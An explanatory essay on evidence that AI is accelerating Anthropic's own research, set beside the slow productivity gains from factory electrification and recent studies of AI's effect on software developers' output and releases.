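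### How much faster the scores are rising

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report these results:

| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
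| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. It is therefore hard to rule out a speedup of only 10% from the scores alone.

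The recent gains may also reflect one big leap by Anthropic rather than a faster pace. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier trend of about 15. But a company that improved by 15 points a year and had a single 14-point breakthrough would also gain 29 points that year, then return to 15. The obvious candidate for a breakthrough is Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. Mowshowitz says that this explanation is defensible based on public models alone, but that the scores of unreleased models make it untenable. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. So the pace has probably increased, though perhaps by less than 1.9 times.

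Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's figures for the earlier period may be too low, which could exaggerate its later speedup, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since a company that starts behind can speed up even if the leaders don't. OpenAI and Google don't seem to have published a comparable estimate.

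### The guess that AI caused 80% of it

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the additional 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used this figure in their forecast.

METR arrived at the 80% by weighing rival explanations. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025 but mattered less by October 2026. The interviews suggested that AI might help by letting researchers test more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. Anthropic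 redacted some of the evidence that METR used to choose between the explanations.

The estimate of AI's contribution is the weakest part of the assessment. Anyone with the scores and dates can calculate how quickly the index rose, but AI's share of that rise depends on how quickly the index would have risen without AI, which nobody observed. Anthropic could get better evidence by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen teams for a month, but METR had only records and interviews. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

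The uncertainty about the total speedup compounds with the uncertainty about AI's share of it. If the total speedup is 1.4 times and AI caused half of the increase, AI made progress 1.2 times as fast. If the total is 3 times and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made progress 2.6 times as fast.

### Four meanings of "twice as fast"

| Meaning | Evidence from Anthropic | Did anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
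| Staff feel faster | About 12 times, in informal polls | Yes, but loosely |
| Tasks finish sooner | 8 times as much code per engineer | Only indirectly |
| Benchmark scores rise faster | 1.9 times | Yes |
| General capability rises faster | No separate figure | No |

**Staff report working faster.** In October, Anthropic's employees voted with emoji in Slack polls on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even careful answers are hard to interpret. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their AI use in May, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Someone who makes twenty charts in the time that two used to take is working faster, but the extra eighteen may add little value.

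Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition, under which a fourfold speedup means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company's models were providing a speedup that large.

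Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good as the old, though others at METR disagree.

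Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a training program. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The test measures how fast the finished program runs, not how much sooner a research project ends. None of these figures comes from timing the same kind of work with and without AI, as METR has done in trials with outside developers.

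METR directly measured benchmark scores rising faster, though there are doubts about the trend. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so they have less room to show further gains.

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader abilities uncertain, so the finding does not establish that general capability is rising faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that limit and summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. If judgment is improving more slowly than coding, general capability could have sped up much less than the index did.

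### Anthropic's own estimate in August

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had already estimated in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for its models.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of the company's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

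A difference of 0.03 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. According to Cotra, the company reaches this threshold, called "dramatic acceleration", when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might be about to reach the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

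METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February. It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse answers, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It added that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

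### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra, who didn't take part in METR's assessment, believes self-improvement could soon become extremely fast. The argument starts from the claim that doubling the pace of overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers.

Suppose that better algorithms and more training computing power each provided half of the old pace. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to supply the whole increase, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to

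√(labour × experiments).

Without extra experiments, tripling progress requires nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. This is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls, but the polls are too rough to support it much. If better models then speed up researchers even more, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

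Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test those ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiments^0.45.

If AI doubles effective labour and the company responds by doubling its experiments, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase (measured in logarithms). Applying that 55% to METR's figure reduces AI's direct share from 80% to 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but that doesn't rule it out for experiments.

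The same objection weakens Cotra's calculation. If experiments grew in proportion to labour, algorithms could improve three times as fast with only three times the labour.

One could still give AI credit for the extra experiments, because AI made them worth running. But a loop that needs more chips at every step will be slower than one that runs on software alone. Tadepalli also assumes that extra computing power doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more of it, but Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or divert them from its customers. If that becomes expensive quickly, the company will have added fewer experiments and AI's direct share will be higher.

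Public spending data can't settle this. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. These totals don't show how much went to experiments or whether that amount grew faster than before. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to share three measurements, one of which is how it allocates computing power. Regular figures on the computing power used for experiments would help test Tadepalli's explanation.

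*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes a position between those of Cotra and Tadepalli. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but still considers an intelligence explosion uncertain. Davidson thinks labour sped up progress without faster growth in computing power, and that this rules out the strictest bottleneck theories. That inference fails if Tadepalli is right about experiments. Even if it holds, computing power could become a bottleneck later.

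*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described early "signs of life". METR mostly observed people working faster with AI, which is still some way from AI designing its own successors.

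### An adopter with few obstacles

An AI company has fewer obstacles to using AI than almost any other organisation. Anthropic's employees get new models before the public does and can ask the people who built the models for help. They do most of their work on computers, and if a tool doesn't suit them, the company can change it. A hospital has to buy the tool, train its staff, protect patients' records and satisfy regulators. The delay between a new capability and its deployment is therefore about as short at Anthropic as it is anywhere.

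Even at Anthropic, AI's effects took time to appear. In February 2025, the evidence that AI helped software engineers was still inconclusive. Twenty months later, if METR's guess is right, AI was the main reason that benchmark scores were rising nearly twice as fast. Much of that time went into building better models, so the delay in adopting each one was shorter than twenty months.

The gains were also smaller for the company's overall progress than for individual tasks. Engineers produced eight times as much code, but the index rose only 1.9 times as fast. Brinsa points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can produce nothing worth keeping.

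## How long earlier technologies took to change the economy

Most organisations have to change much more than an AI laboratory does before a new technology pays off. The best-known example is electric power. American factories began using it in the 1880s, but it did little for their productivity until the 1920s.

Economists took up this history because of computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David responded with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). According to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, David argued that a thoughtful observer in 1900 would likewise have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

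### One motor in place of one steam engine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceilings. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and that one broken shaft could stop a roomful of machines.

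At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one motor drove more than a thousand looms. From the 1890s, many owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. Unit drive, which put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts, became widespread only in the 1920s.

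Saving energy was never going to transform these businesses. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving on 3% lowered total costs by just 0.75%. Unit drive had a much larger benefit, because owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without disturbing the others, and run cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who often credited electric drive with 20–30% more output from the same machines, floor space and workers. (These were enthusiasts' own estimates, so the typical gain may have been smaller.)

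The horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* and the productivity indexes in Devine's paper show how late the national gains came:

| Decade | Electric share of factory power at the end | Change in output per hour worked | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1899–1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 55% | +12% | −18% |
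| 1919–1929 | 82% | +72% | +52% |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, yet output per hour had grown slightly more slowly than in earlier decades. Total factor productivity compares output with labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). Productivity would take about 350 years to double at the first rate and about 13 years at the second.

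### Why the gains took forty years

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Tearing one down rarely paid, so owners added motors to their existing equipment. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, was also expensive to install because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. A factory therefore needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional utilities began to replace factories' own generators. Investment boomed in the 1920s, and many firms could finally build single-storey factories designed for electric power.

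Some of the delay occurs because a new technology raises national productivity only as firms adopt it. If a redesigned factory needs 20% less labour and capital, national productivity rises by about 0.2% in a year when 1% of production moves to such factories, and by about 1% in a year when 5% does. Firms usually switch slowly at first and fastest around the halfway point, so most of the gain comes late.

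Electricity was only one cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s, and David and Wright consider a purely technological explanation inadequate. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently.

More recent research disputes how much of the delay came from reorganisation. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. Within 70 km of a plant, the energy-intensive industries became more productive within about ten years of electricity's arrival. By 1920 their productivity had risen about 10% more, relative to other industries, than it had in counties farther away. They had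 also changed their equipment and the mix of jobs. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without considering location, the long delay reappeared.

Many factories therefore spent most of the forty years waiting for cheap power, and managers who had it reorganised fairly quickly. The two accounts overlap, since David and Wright also stress the price of electricity, but they have different implications for a technology that is cheap from the start.

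### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

They had few records of when each technology first arrived, so they estimated the dates from how its use grew. For example, if one country's curve of truck numbers has the same shape as another's but lies thirty years to the right, trucks probably arrived there thirty years later. If the curve has the same timing but lies lower, the country adopted trucks at the same time but used fewer of them.

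Individual cases vary widely around the average. In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn reported an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance, and differences between countries for only 18%. The average alone is therefore a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive.

Lags have also shortened, and this began long before computers. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization study that added newer digital and energy technologies to the data, puts the average lag across 31 technologies at 41 years and confirms the decline. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that gaps between countries closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

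A technology can arrive early and still be little used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon they adopted technologies but widened in how much they used them. The gap in use matters more for AI, because an online model can reach most of the world on the day of its release. The lag from invention to arrival would then be close to zero, but it would also have been short for an American mill that bought one large motor in 1890 and kept the shafts that carried power to its machines.

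### The productivity J-curve

Even when firms reorganise, official statistics can miss it for years. A firm may pay its staff to redesign jobs, retrain colleagues and adapt software. National accounts include the cost of this work but don't count the improved organisation as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this omission affects measured productivity.

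In a hypothetical firm, 100 people make 100 units a year. For one year, ten of them work on a reorganisation and the other ninety make 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the reorganisation is worth the work that went into it. The next year all 100 people work in production and make 115 units, so measured productivity is 15% above where it started. If 5 of the 15 extra units are a normal return on the earlier investment, as they would be for a new machine, the real improvement is only 10%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then overshoots, roughly in the shape of a J.

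Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much investment of this kind American firms had made alongside computer hardware and software. Counting it raises the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. Their 2018 working paper gives an adjustment of 11.3% for the end of 2004. Official figures therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The gap was still widening decades after firms began buying computers, so computing as a whole had not reached the overshoot. AI's effect was small at the time but growing.

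The J-curve means that flat productivity statistics don't prove AI is useless, but it gives little reason to expect a boom, because a technology that never pays off would produce the same dip. Nobody directly observes the investment missing from the statistics, and firms also spend money on dead ends, as David (2000) points out in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

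### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply small effects. Their forecast that this will take decades is a median outcome, and they don't attach probabilities to it. Their argument depends mainly on three obstacles.

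One cause of delay is the gap between capability and reliability. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 67% of the time. That might be impressive in a test, but a firm would still have to pay someone to check every result. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% would bring the rate for the whole job to 98%, but this may take developers years of work on a product.

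The need to prove safety slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. To be 95% confident that a system makes a dangerous error in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital would need to see about 30,000 cases without such an error. A more capable model doesn't make those cases arrive any faster, and if it behaves differently from the last one, the hospital may have to start the count again.

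Then organisations have to change. Someone must decide which tasks to hand over, who answers for mistakes and what happens to the people who used to do the work. These decisions involve negotiation, law and trust, and higher benchmark scores do little to speed them up.

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani when the three announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than the technology will, and their forecast now depends almost entirely on such obstacles outside the laboratory. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of a very fast takeoff, but STABL plans to look for early signs of recursive self-improvement.

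They criticise some of those obstacles, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. A legislature could lift such a ban in a single session, so part of the delay they predict depends on political choices that can't be forecast from economic history.

### Existing networks and new firms

People who expect faster effects argue that AI differs from electricity in ways that remove most of the delay. Two of their arguments have close historical parallels.

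**AI spreads over existing networks.** Electricity needed power stations, transmission lines and new motors, while an office can start using AI on the computers it already has. Fiszbein and colleagues found that factories with cheap power nearby benefited decades before the country as a whole, which supports this argument. Britain, another example, built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as America's. Japan had overtaken the United States by 1930 using borrowed technology, and both countries could avoid some of the Americans' mistakes.

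Computers could use the existing electricity supply, but Solow still couldn't find their effect in the productivity statistics. David notes that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, partly because people had to learn to use it. By one measure, computers took 18 years to grow from about 0.5% to 38% of the services that American firms got from their equipment, while electric motors took 25 years to make the same advance in their share of factory power. David considers even this comparison too favourable to computers, because the computer figures include improvements in quality.

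Ready-made infrastructure has therefore shortened delays, but none of these cases shows a whole economy changing in a year or two. The electrification data come mostly from censuses ten years apart, so they can't rule out very fast local gains.

**New firms can be built around AI.** The writer Gwern argues that existing companies depend so heavily on human workers that they must be redesigned to exploit automation. Otherwise they end up with absurdities such as software that imitates an office worker clicking through old programs. A new firm has no old programs to work around. Gwern thinks the potential for change can build up while such obstacles delay it, and that the change can then come abruptly, for instance in a crisis.

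In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) studied North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that investments in old technology kept established firms from taking full advantage of electricity. Nationally, productivity growth sped up abruptly in 13 of 14 industry groups in the 1920s, after decades in which little seemed to happen.

New firms still need time to grow. If they start with 1% of a market and double their share every two years, they reach half of it after about eleven years. They may grow much faster in software, where a company can add customers without building anything, but a new hospital or bank needs buildings, licences and the public's trust. New firms in 1900 had no old equipment to replace and could have used electric motors from the start, but the national transition was still slow.

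### A technology that does the work of adopting it

The other two arguments concern things that no earlier technology could do, so past cases offer only loose comparisons. David also warned that even close numerical similarities between electricity and computers might be coincidences, and that nobody can predict the path of one from the history of the other.

**AI can help install itself.** Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can help reorganise the workplace around it by studying how an office works, writing the code that connects it to old databases, and training the staff. If the delay comes mainly from a shortage of expertise, this could shorten it enormously, and the quick progress of Britain and Japan suggests that borrowing expertise does help. But AI would speed up only part of the process. A firm might get an excellent reorganisation plan in an afternoon and then spend a year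 persuading its managers, unions and regulators to accept it. Amdahl's formula applies here as it does in the laboratory, though nobody has measured what share of a typical reorganisation AI could do.

**AI may replace whole workers.** If an AI system can read the same emails, use the same software and take instructions from the same manager as an employee, a firm can benefit without redesigning anything. Swapping one steam engine for one electric motor was also a simple replacement, and it achieved very little, mainly because fuel was such a small expense. But in a firm where wages are 60% of costs, a 25% saving on wages lowers total costs by 15%, even if the firm works as before. Replacement alone may therefore achieve more when the technology replaces labour.

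Whether AI can do this depends on its capabilities, and how quickly factories adopted motors is not evidence either way. The AI would have to do an employee's entire job dependably, including the parts that need judgment. As long as it can't, people have to do the rest, and the firm again has to work out how to divide the job between them and the AI.

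## Experiments and output records in software work

Programmers have gone further than most people in splitting their work with AI, and researchers can follow that work through detailed records. A developer saves each batch of changes as a commit. Related commits go into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the program. Eventually the developer publishes a new version as a release. Researchers can count the output at each stage and see how much of a gain in coding speed reaches the finished product.

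### METR's first trial

The best-known experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. They had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

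Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear faster by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Earlier experiments that found AI made programmers 21% or 56% faster used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server.

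The trial can't show what AI does for people who are new to a project, or for projects with lower standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and newer models are far more capable. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. Their finding about perception may stay relevant longer, because it gives a reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speedup, including those Anthropic's employees gave in Slack polls.

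### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. AI changed task times by an estimated −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR (2026) calls the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

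The main problem was selection. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four, so it saves 33% overall. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

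METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) roughly estimated how much selection matters. AI saved 6% of developers' time across METR's whole sample, but 12% on tasks where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to about 20%. The real figure could be higher, because AI may have saved more time on the missing tasks than on any in the sample.

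These problems get worse as AI improves. A randomised trial needs some people to work without AI, and those who would lose the most by doing so are the most likely to refuse. The trial also becomes more expensive. At $50 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $100 in the AI group and $1,000 in the other.

Long experience with AI could bias the result in the opposite direction. In a reply on programmer Simon Willison's blog, a member of METR's study team pointed out that heavy users might become worse at programming without AI. A trial would then find a larger speedup even if AI had not become any more helpful.

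METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers could then not hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. In December 2026, METR's front page still featured the 2025 trial and no newer one with developers.

METR's later evidence comes from methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In its spring 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when the first trial found a slowdown. The respondents were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also checked the public work of two people who claimed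 at least tenfold gains, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

*Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (Deng, 2026) uses transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Deng estimated how long each task would have taken without AI and divided this by the time the person spent on it with AI. The result is only an upper bound on the productivity gain because people wouldn't have done all of those tasks without AI.

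### Time saved and value gained

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how large this difference can be. Suppose that without AI, a document takes one hour to write and a pull request takes five. A developer who splits an eight-hour day equally between them produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request. If AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour and the developer still splits the day equally, they produce 4 of each.

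The work done in a day before AI would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so productivity seems to have risen by 67%. The work done in a day with AI would have taken 24 hours without it, which suggests a rise of 200%. The increase in value is between the two, and is 124% if the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests.

A trial's result depends on which tasks people choose for it. If they include many tasks that they would do only because AI has made them easier, the trial can overstate the value gained.

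### A company that ordered a doubling

Company records include the work that developers withheld from METR. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement.

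AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and the estimated gain reached about 1.5 times at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the method can't separate AI's contribution, for instance through better models, from other causes. He and colleagues therefore put AI's total effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

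Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but being productive may also lead people to use AI more. One stricter method put the average effect of adoption at 14%, although He and colleagues argue that this method understates gains that grow with use.

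The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, even though a target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pull requests. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how valuable the new code was.

Adoption also raised output more in newer code repositories, by 44% in those created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may help explain why METR's first trial, on large and mature projects, found no speedup.

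Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI tools reviewed about 84% of pull requests.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. If less human review lets more faults through, some of the problems may appear later.

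Other organisations may not have cut back on human review as much. In open-source repositories from AI developers and other large organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a typical gap of 8 percentage points in human review between pull requests with and without traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very active people caused it.

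He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case. It set no limit on spending on AI tools, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

### From lines of code to releases

A merged pull request is still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people were secretly using such tools.

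The table shows the increase at each stage about five to seven months after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while the newer agents can write and edit whole files. The "predicted" column comes from the bottleneck model explained below.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete and agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point | 1,630% |
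| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

With all the tools together, developers made 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases. This fits Amdahl's formula if the work that AI sped up originally made up about 36% of the effort behind a release. Even if AI did that part instantly, releases would rise by only 56%.

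Demirer and colleagues apply similar mathematics to every stage in turn. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work, such as testing and review. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A, this stage's output grows by a factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ).

Here θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the previous one, and ρ is the same substitution parameter as in the models of AI research, where −1 gives Amdahl's formula. Demirer and colleagues' best fit for autocomplete is θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. The lower ρ makes human work harder to replace than it is in Amdahl's formula.

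Repeating the calculation five times gives the predictions in the table. With these values, unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%, compared with 9% from tripling the amount of code. Someone still has to combine the code into a working change, test it, review it and decide what belongs in the next version.

Agents raised releases by another 20%, more than faster coding alone could produce in the model. Demirer and colleagues explain that agents also help at later stages, for example by preparing whole pull requests. The bottleneck can therefore move as AI takes over more of the work.

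The GitHub data show where the gain shrinks, but they can't show directly that human work is the cause. For review, the company's records provide better evidence. The GitHub figures also have weaknesses:

- The totals add up effects from different groups, because the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025.
- The release figures cover only developers who had published releases shortly before adopting AI. Among Claude Code users, this left about 2,800 of more than 17,000.
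- People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. When Demirer and colleagues tested this with Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, commits were still 23% higher months later. This is too small to explain the 109% rise from agents that work alongside a developer, but it could account for part of it.

The two studies also suggest different reasons why gains grow over time. At the company, gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and the gap between AI users and non-users didn't widen after any of three major model releases. On GitHub, the effect on the earliest Claude Code users' commits levelled off and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If better models are the main cause, new capabilities can raise coding output within weeks, but if practice matters more, the gains take months. The company data are weak evidence on this point because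 few developers there still worked without AI when the later models came out.

### New apps without new users

A release has little effect if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, and the number of new apps in Google's Play store recovered modestly after a long decline. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling. For Apple, the study had to use the number of ratings in place of downloads. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

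It is plausible that releases are simply lagging behind the code. Coding agents spread widely only in 2025, the study followed developers for about 30 weeks after adoption, and the effect on releases grew gradually. Someone who used AI to begin a much more ambitious program might need another year to finish it.

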